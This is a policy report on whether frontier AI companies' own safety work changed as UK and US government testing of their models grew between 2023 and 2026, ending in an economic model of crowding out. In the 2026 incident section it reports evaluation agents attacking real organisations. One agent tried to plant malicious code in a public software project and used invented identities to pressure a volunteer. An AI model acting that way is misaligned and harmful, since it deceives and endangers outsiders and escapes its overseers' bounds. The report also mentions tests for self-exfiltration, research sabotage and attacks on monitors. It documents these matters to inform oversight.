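# Whether AI companies' own safety work changed as government testing of their models expanded, 2023 to 2026

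## What counts as safety effort and what outsiders can see

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write prose and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks unsupervised. The six relevant to this report are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Most of them employ staff who assess whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer networks, or could itself act against its operators' instructions, and who build safeguards against those risks.

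Governments have more recently begun to test the same models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do most of this work. UK AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Neither existed at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 CAISI alone had completed more than 40 evaluations. They are best known for pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the developer releases it. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure what the underlying model can do.

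Developers also publish documents about their own safety work. A safety framework sets out which model abilities require which safeguards. A system card, released with a particular model, describes the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks.

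While government testing grew, the developers also reorganised their safety teams, lost some well-known safety researchers and rewrote their frameworks. Whether government testing caused any of this depends first on how one defines "safety effort".

### Internal safety effort

Internal safety effort is whatever a developer itself devotes to reducing risks from its models. It includes people, counted by the share of their working week that goes to safety. It also includes time, because a large team with four days before a launch may find fewer problems than a small team with six weeks. Money and computing power count too, and in AI research they are nearly the same thing, because running a large model through thousands of tests uses the same scarce chips that train the next model and serve customers. The last component is authority, meaning whether any safety staff can delay a release or can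 only advise the person who decides.

Effort in this sense differs from its results. A new model may resist misuse better than the last one because the developer worked harder, or because somebody found an easier method. It may also resist misuse less well despite extra work, since a more capable model can be used to do harm in new ways. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the safety share of what each company publishes and finds that OpenAI does much better than its reputation suggests, though the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. This share measures output, so a short note and a year of experiments can each count as one publication, and unpublished work is not counted.

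Disclosure should also be kept separate from effort and results. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, seven outside experts grade nine companies on indicators of all three kinds: whether a company runs controlled trials of how much its model helps would-be wrongdoers (effort), how its models score on safety benchmarks (results), and whether it publishes its models' standing instructions (disclosure). OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. Readers cannot tell from the grade alone whether effort, results or disclosure changed, and the organisers also added two indicators between those editions, on safety incidents and military use.

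Authority is the hardest component to count. Suppose a developer has a safety team of 20 people under one head, who sees every test result and speaks at the meeting that approves a release. The company then splits the team evenly among four product groups, where they report to the product managers. Headcount is still 20, but if the product groups use one day a week of each person's time for other work, the company has the equivalent of 16 full-time safety posts. Nobody represents safety at the release meeting any more, so authority has also fallen unless the company gives it to someone else.

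Separate groups may also miss risks that come from a combination of abilities. One group might find that a model is good at breaking into servers and another that it can work for many hours without help, and each finding might look tolerable alone. OpenAI described a combination of this kind in its answers to the Future of Life Institute, saying that a model with strong hacking ability and long-range autonomy could plausibly copy itself out of the company's systems if it were inclined to.

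On the other hand, the split might help. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which covers a real reorganisation, includes the argument that a central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings without acting on them, and that splitting it brings the analysis closer to the engineering work. An outsider who knows only that the team of 20 no longer exists, or only that all 20 people kept their jobs, cannot tell whether safety effort rose or fell.

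Government testing may have led developers to do less safety work themselves because a state institute was also checking their models (crowding out), or it may have led them to do more (crowding in). Or it may have made no difference. The comparison is with what the same company would have done without government testing, so a safety team that grew between 2023 and 2026 does not rule out crowding out, since it might otherwise have grown faster. The effect may also differ between components of safety work. A company could hire more safety researchers but give them less time with each model.

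### What is public about each component

We found no series of safety headcount or spending figures that covers 2023 to 2026 under one definition for any of the six developers. Microsoft's headcount figures come closest. In May 2023 it had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023). Microsoft gave these figures in the announcement in which it confirmed that it had dissolved an ethics team. A year later, The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024) reported 400 people, more than half of them full-time. The total had grown by about a seventh and the full-time staff by more than half. Some of the added members were existing employees, so part of the increase was reassignment. Responsible AI also covers more than the severe risks that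 government institutes test for.

On 20 April 2026, the Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a survey that asked for their approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical safety staff, counting each person only once. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, putting the technical staff of its safety centre at "10+". OpenAI instead named two leaders and eight subteams or projects, and Anthropic and Meta named several teams. Google DeepMind returned the survey, but the table of responses shows no answer from it to this question. xAI did not return the survey, and Microsoft was not among the nine companies.

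Outside estimates of safety staff do not fill the gap, because they differ by an order of magnitude. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 15 full-time technical safety staff at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. It counts only teams that work full-time on technical safety research or on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and infers numbers partly from what those teams publish. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) gives a rough estimate. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary, reports it as about 373 people among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with roughly 200 of them at OpenAI. The two estimates for OpenAI cannot be read as a trend, even though they are about a year apart and the later one is about thirteen times larger.

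Job advertisements are another substitute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed open roles at the leading developers and found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's listings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. The combined share of all other work must have fallen, but a safety team can keep growing even if its share of listings shrinks.

The time spent on safety testing is harder for outsiders to observe than the number of people working on it. System cards mainly list tests and scores, and seldom include the days and staff behind them. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had had before a release. The two answers in its table are both "more than two weeks", on a scale that went up to more than five. The developers' own testers may have had longer. It can also be unclear when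 testing stopped. Google DeepMind acknowledged in the survey that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests. The summary in its model card (Google's term for a system card) omitted those changes. OpenAI answered that outside safety tests had finished after broad internal deployment, so a measure of testing time up to the public launch does not account for the period when staff across the company were already using the model.

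Published figures on company spending are mostly totals. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a sale of shares, on 26 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported from the filing that computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion in the same months of 2025. These totals don't show whether safety research's share rose or fell. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, because they rarely disclose it. Large announcements can also mislead. When asked in the survey about its plans for keeping advanced AI controllable, OpenAI cited an initial $25 billion commitment by its nonprofit arm, the OpenAI Foundation. That money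 is for curing disease and for "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and industry standards, and it does not show the budget of OpenAI's own safety teams.

Outsiders can read what authority a company gives its safety staff on paper, but they can see little of how that authority is used. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to document the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results and safeguards. Employees may request a summary. The public gets OpenAI's account of the tests and of its reasons for a release, which the company may redact or shorten where necessary. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leadership can override the group, and that it remains unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executives. A list of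 the occasions on which safety staff asked for a delay, with the outcome of each, would show how much authority they have in practice. Without one, outsiders cannot distinguish a safety team that never objects from one whose objections management ignores, since the model comes out on schedule in both cases.

### How the public record leans

Much of what the public knows about these companies comes from the press. Journalists report events, so they are more likely to cover a closure or resignation, which has a date and often a well-known name attached, than routine hiring. If a developer loses five prominent researchers and hires fifteen unknown ones, its safety team grows by ten while newspapers run five stories about its decline. A count of news stories would therefore be biased towards showing crowding out, even if none had occurred.

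Many of these stories also rely on anonymous employees, who may know only their own part of the company, and some of whom have a grievance. They are still the main check on what a company prefers to leave out, and the Future of Life Institute credits investigative journalism with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed. The same index criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a person to criticise the company, so how many complaints become public depends partly on employees' contracts as well as on conditions at the company.

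People can agree on the facts of a company's safety work and still disagree about how to describe them. In August 2026 TNW relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, but they disagree about whether "disbanded" is the right word for the change. TNW conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

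Companies' own accounts of their safety work tend to favour the companies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over which of outside testers' findings go into its system cards, and Google DeepMind said the same of its model cards. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims in its index and has to assume that official reports are truthful. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a review of thirty AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) whose developers shared plenty about what the products could do but withheld evidence about safety practices. A prospectus deserves somewhat more trust than a blog post, because US securities law penalises false statements in it. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, but it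 was also presenting itself to investors as the safety-first company.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with major gaps on computing resources. Any apparent decline in safety effort after 2024 may therefore be partly a decline in reporting.

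Confidentiality hides some of the most useful evidence about how government testing affects companies' own safety work. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that pre-release results are covered by non-disclosure agreements or need its approval to be disclosed, and that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, including CAISI and UK AISI for some of their tests. If one of the institutes found a weakness and the developer assigned ten engineers to it for a month, that would be crowding in, but outsiders might never learn of it.

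## How government testing of AI models grew from 2023 to 2026

### From the Bletchley summit to the first joint tests

The British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023. That November it hosted the world's first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a permanent AI Safety Institute. Critics argued that the institute might slow innovation or duplicate work that technology companies were already doing, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The institute could not require developers to hand over their models, so its testing depended on what they chose to share.

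It is hard to establish how much the companies handed over in the first months. UK AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing and had taken on 23 researchers since October 2023, but the summary on its blog doesn't name any developers. Its first technical results, published three months later, covered five language models that the public was already using (AISI, 2024). Those results showed that the institute could run tests, but not that companies would let it test models before launch.

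The United States created its own institute under a 2023 executive order from President Biden. In April 2024 the UK and US institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. The US institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The two institutes published their first joint results in November 2024, a pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and followed with one of OpenAI's o1 in December. These are the earliest pre-deployment evaluations in UK AISI's blog index that name a model, although the institute had been testing models since at least February 2024.

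### What a test consists of

The institutes do not test every model. UK AISI said in October 2024 that it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the general ability of the best existing ones. Its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote in September 2026 that its access covered models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A smaller update can therefore be released without any government test.

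The model under test usually differs from the one customers get, since its safeguards are often reduced. UK AISI can switch off a developer's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests or actions, because developers treat it as a "trusted testing partner" (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The model may also be unfinished. UK AISI's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, used a pre-release snapshot, and a developer can keep training or adjusting a model after testers have seen it.

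UK AISI's first results covered whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack, whether it could provide expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether it could take long sequences of actions that people might find hard to control, and how well its safeguards held up. The institute later tested for other risks. In November 2025 it reported on tests of whether Claude models were misaligned, meaning inclined to act against their users' or developers' intentions, and in April 2026 on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. By July 2026 its staff were also attacking the internal monitors that frontier developers use to watch their own AI systems. This work directly tests part of a company's internal safety effort, while the earlier projects tested its products.

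CAISI's remit covers fewer types of risk but more countries. The Commerce Department renamed the centre in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. The centre must also assess foreign adversaries' AI systems, which takes up staff time but puts no pressure on American developers.

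Cyber tests are the best documented. Evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network of computers, and give the model a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. The model works as an agent, issuing commands and using the results to choose its next step, without human help, until it succeeds or exhausts its budget. Evaluators repeat the test because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time. In The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). With so few attempts, two equally capable models could easily differ by that much through chance, so the results are stronger evidence that some models can complete the attack than that one model is better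 at it than the other.

The institutes also have to keep replacing their tests, because once a model passes almost all of them, they can't measure how much better the next model is. UK AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend and succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks in the set.

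Developers give the institutes access voluntarily, so they control how long the institutes have a model. They also decide what to do about the results. UK AISI passes its findings to the developer and to national security officials, and it may publish them. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says this strengthens safeguards in real systems. CAISI likewise says its agreements drive "voluntary product improvements". Both bodies have an interest in the tests appearing useful, and neither statement identifies a change that a developer would not have made anyway.

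Neither institute could block a release, even if its tests produced alarming results. As Eastern Eye notes, UK AISI is not a regulator and does not approve or ban models, and CAISI tests under voluntary agreements. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) contrasts AI with drug development and car manufacturing, for which governments have built dedicated safety reviews.

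Companies that dealt with CAISI knew that other parts of the US government had the power to intervene. Earlier in 2026 the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The report does not connect that decision with a CAISI test.

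### New names in 2025 and new agreements in 2026

The British and US institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US institute would become CAISI, and complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. His department still kept the voluntary testing agreements among CAISI's tasks.

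Testing in Britain continued to grow under the new name. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models. That month it also extended its partnership with Google DeepMind through a new research agreement. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it to only one non-American body, UK AISI, for a safety assessment, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The institute published its evaluation within a week.

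On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities, so five of the six frontier developers now had agreements with it. The agreements allow testing before and after release, and in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. On the same day UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft to test high-risk abilities and safeguards.

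The more than 40 evaluations that NIST reported in that announcement cannot simply be added to Britain's 30 models, because one model can undergo several evaluations and the institutes tested some of the same models together. It is also unclear how many of CAISI's evaluations took place before release, since the announcement gives the total after describing both pre-release and post-release work. The totals show that government testing went from nothing to a regular activity in about three years, but they cannot be used to calculate a yearly growth rate.

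### The executive order and the limits on CAISI

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the security agencies a larger part in testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the procedure. A small group of national security officials builds a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the developers share them with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

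The 30 days are a maximum, and a developer may decline to take part. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which can be well before the public does. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The federation objects that the same official writes and applies the standard, and that no expert outside the government can catch a mistake.

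CAISI soon lost much of its public role. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal (republished in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*) cited people familiar with the matter who said that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the order. White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI kept testing models internally. According to the same report, OpenAI had urged officials to preserve CAISI's power.

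UK AISI still published some of its joint work with CAISI. In July 2026 it released their joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Because that model came from a foreign competitor, the assessment is little evidence of whether CAISI could still publish an unwelcome finding about an American one.

The administration had finalised its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities by 4 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In September it reached an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, but around the start of November it declined to hand over key documents about the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, citing a letter from the National Cyber Director's office. Outsiders therefore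 knew the framework existed but lacked documents they would need to judge how demanding it was.

The centre was small and unstable. Its annual budget was US$10 million, according to Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa*, an account of an Associated Press investigation. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his starting, and his replacement resigned after some months. Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped. By November the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and was publishing no research.

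A count of signed agreements therefore overstates how steadily US testing grew. Three more developers signed agreements in May 2026, but the centre that had to test their models then lost its director and its freedom to publish. The number of evaluations it completed after May is not public.

### Interruptions of British testing in 2026

UK AISI interrupted part of its programme that summer after its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. The institute had been testing seven models on two cyber ranges, in 122 runs, and had given them access to the open internet so that they could download the tools a human attacker would use. In 10 of the runs, agents had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to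 insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it, which the volunteer refused to do.

The institute stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October 2026, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could now resume most evaluation activity. It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them.

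Some British testing continued despite the pause. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September. On 28 September, the institute reported that in simulations the model attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic had meanwhile paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", after disclosing on 30 July that Claude models had reached real systems during evaluations. Anthropic announced on 31 August that the tests were resuming. For part of August, UK AISI therefore could not have run its riskiest tests on a new Anthropic model even if its own systems had been ready.

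Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. Five months earlier, UK AISI had been the only foreign body with access to Mythos Preview.

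Politico then reported on 24 September that the National Cyber Director's office at the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Two days before the story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company immediately commented, so it is unclear whether UK AISI saw any of those models before release.

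The request concerned the order of testing, so Britain could in principle receive a model once the Americans had finished. In practice, the delay could use up the time left before launch. UK AISI did get access to GPT-6 Astra, so if the official was right that the policy applied to every model, a US review did not always use up that time.

The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. If the report is right, formal permission to share models returned less than two weeks after UK AISI said it could resume most of its testing.

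### Which developers the institutes reached

The dates below for Britain are publication dates, mainly from UK AISI's blog, so a developer may have given access to a model earlier. Some tests in the last column took place after the model's release.

| Developer | First UK test or partnership on record | First US agreement | Examples of models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2024 (o1) | August 2024 | o1, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
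| Anthropic | November 2024 (upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview |
| Google DeepMind | Before December 2025, when the two sides extended their partnership | May 2026 | None named on the blog |
| Microsoft | May 2026 (partnership) | May 2026 | None named on the blog |
| xAI | None named on the blog | May 2026 | None named on the blog |
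| Meta | Undated; Eastern Eye lists it among cooperating developers | None announced by May 2026 | None named on the blog |

Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed agreements with the United States almost two years before the other three companies, and nearly all the published British results on named American models are for their models. The institutes keep some results private, so a company missing from the published results may still have had its models tested. xAI's May 2026 agreement with CAISI is the only firm evidence that it has a testing relationship with either institute.

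Meta's involvement in government testing is the least clear. Eastern Eye lists the company among the developers that work with UK AISI to test their latest systems, but gives no date or model. No entry title or summary on UK AISI's blog up to late October 2026 mentions a test of a Meta model or a partnership with the company. In the US, CAISI had announced agreements with the other five frontier developers by May 2026, but not with Meta.

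Meta has released many of its models as open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A government institute can test such a model after release without the company's help, but by then it is too late to warn the company before release, and the company cannot withdraw files that people have already copied. Meta therefore comes closest of the six companies to being outside government pre-deployment testing, although Eastern Eye's account makes it unsafe to assume that it had none.

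### The December results and the push for mandatory review

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with a US security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it contains no deliberately planted weaknesses. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

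GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed on AISI's hardened cyber range, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and US$168 of computing per run, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and US$429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures are compatible if five hours was the time of a single quick run, but neither article reports this.

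These times affect how long testers need access to a model. Ten consecutive runs at GPT-6 Astra's median time would take almost 18 days of a 30-day window. Testers can run attempts in parallel, but they also need time to build the range and study what the model did. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time it was used.

The institute described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or a human helper might have improved them. But other features of the test made the models' task easier. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching the network, and a router fault let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh, an NCSC official, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation,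 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still informative, because that older model failed on the same range.

Some American legislators wanted to make government testing compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Under the bill, developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and could extend its review by another 30. In general, a developer could release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

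The bill would let a US testing body hold back a release, which CAISI cannot do. It would give that power to the NSA, although CAISI has the longer public record of testing these models. The 60-day limit would reduce the risk that a slow review blocks a product indefinitely, but a model could be released before its review was finished if the agency lacked the staff to complete it in time.

Other proposals would have strengthened CAISI or relied on outside reviewers. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would have established CAISI in law, which Congress had never done, and authorised US$100 million a year for it, ten times its reported budget. Under the draft, CAISI would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary standards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The sponsors later split up the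 draft. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act of 23 July, would require developers to submit to review by independent verification organisations. In September it was still waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

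Gottheimer and Lawler's bill went to two House committees. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, but their plans for AI legislation were still unclear at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress convenes in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

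## How government testing could raise or lower a company's own effort

Government testing could lead a company to do less of its own safety work or more. In a simple economic model, either response can make sense for a company that only wants to keep its costs down.

### A simple model of effort

The numbers here are illustrations, not estimates, and effort has no natural unit. Let e be the company's own safety effort, g the amount of government testing, and c the cost of one unit of effort. Let L be the company's loss, for example from lawsuits and lost customers, if a released AI model fails badly. L includes harm to other people only to the extent that the company pays for it.

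Suppose first that government testing does the same job as the company's effort. The chance of a failure is exp(−(a·e + b·g)), which equals 1, or certainty, when nobody does any safety work. It falls with each extra unit of work, but by less each time. The constant a measures how effective a unit of company effort is, and b measures the same for a unit of government testing. The company chooses e to minimise

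L·exp(−(a·e + b·g)) + c·e

The first term is the company's average loss from failures and the second is its spending on safety. The company gains by adding effort until one more unit would cost as much as it saves, which happens at

e = (ln(aL/c) − b·g) / a

where ln is the natural logarithm. Let a = 1, b = 0.5 and L/c = 10. Without government testing, the company's best effort is 2.30. With one unit of testing it is 1.80. Total protection, a·e + b·g, is 2.30 both times, and so the chance of failure stays at 10%. The public gets no extra safety from the testing, because the company saves exactly as much effort as the testers replace. This continues until g reaches about 4.6. The company then makes no effort at all, and only further testing reduces the risk.

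Now suppose instead that each fault the testers find delays the release, at a cost of D to the company. The testers find more faults if they test more and fewer if the company has already removed some, so the number they find is g·exp(−a·e). The company minimises

D·g·exp(−a·e) + c·e

and its best effort is

e = ln(aDg/c) / a

With a = 1 and D/c = 5, doubling government testing (g) from 1 to 2 raises the company's effort from 1.61 to 2.30. The testers still find 0.2 faults on average, because they test twice as much but the product has half as many faults. The number of faults the institutes recorded could therefore have stayed the same while companies were working harder.

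Government testing can raise or lower a company's own effort because it changes how much loss an hour of that effort prevents. The hour prevents less if testers remove some of the risk themselves, and more if they increase the loss from each remaining fault.

Both effects can operate at once. When the delay cost, D, is added to the first equation with the first set of numbers, one unit of testing raises effort if D is more than about 3.9 times c and lowers it otherwise. For example, effort rises from 2.30 to 2.40 if D is 5 times c, but falls to 2.09 if D is only twice c. Voluntary agreements keep D low unless the company chooses to wait for repairs, whereas the bill from Gottheimer and Lawler would raise it.

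Published economic models also differ on whether AI regulation raises or lowers a company's own safety effort. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. Their revenue depends on the safety and performance of the final product, and they agree in advance how to split it. If a regulator sets a weak safety standard for the specialist alone, the specialist must meet it whatever the developer does. The developer can then invest less, and the final product may end up less safe than it would have been without regulation. In a numerical example with three specialists, this happened in two of the three uses. Setting a standard for the developer as well avoided the problem.

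*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such backfiring. In its model, one developer serves several competing firms, and a minimum safety level raises investment whether it applies to the developer or to the firms. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. His model covers lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out the catastrophic risks that concern government institutes. Both papers study compulsory standards, whereas UK AISI and CAISI set none. The papers support only the general point that a developer may reduce its own effort when somebody else has to deal with a problem, and that small changes in the assumptions can remove this effect.

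### Ways that testing could reduce effort

A developer could rely on an institute's results instead of running its own tests. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) points out that global auditing standards already require a company's chief auditor to coordinate with outside providers of assurance and to consider relying on their work. Relying on outside tests avoids duplication, and it may be sensible where a government knows more than the company, as with classified information about weapons.

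However, a developer can rely on outsiders only for the risks those outsiders test. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that external assurance still largely excludes the risks from companies' own use of new models before release. If reliance were common, system cards would give an institute's results for risks that developers used to test themselves and no longer do.

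Government testing might also protect a company's reputation. Schwartz, in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, argued that a government "stamp of approval" would help OpenAI win trust and that the company would not want its competitors to get one first. If customers and courts blame a company less for a failure because a government had tested the model, L falls. Cutting L/c from 10 to 5 lowers the company's best effort from 2.30 to 1.61. If the testing removes no risk, the chance of failure doubles to 20%. The public is then worse off than in the first case above, where the testers made up for the lost effort.

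OpenAI has argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that this work should strengthen CAISI. Its stated reason is that it wants a single national regime instead of separate state laws, but a company might also take this position because it wanted to rely on government tests or share the blame for failures. Better evidence that a company was using government tests to protect its reputation would be a launch announcement that cited an institute in place of the company's own results, or a statement after an accident that pointed to government tests.

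Publicity can also hurt a company, because a fault is more damaging when the bad result is published. After CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, a company could still announce that CAISI had tested its model, but the public would not see an unfavourable result.

The institutes also compete with companies for staff. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, according to Fortune (2026). An institute must therefore recruit many of its experienced staff from these companies, or hire newcomers whom the companies also want. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector.

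In the equations, scarcer staff means a higher c, and doubling c reduces effort as much as halving L does. The signs would be departing employees who name an institute as their next employer, safety vacancies that stay open longer, and pay that rises faster for safety researchers than for other researchers. A company may also gain later by hiring people an institute has trained.

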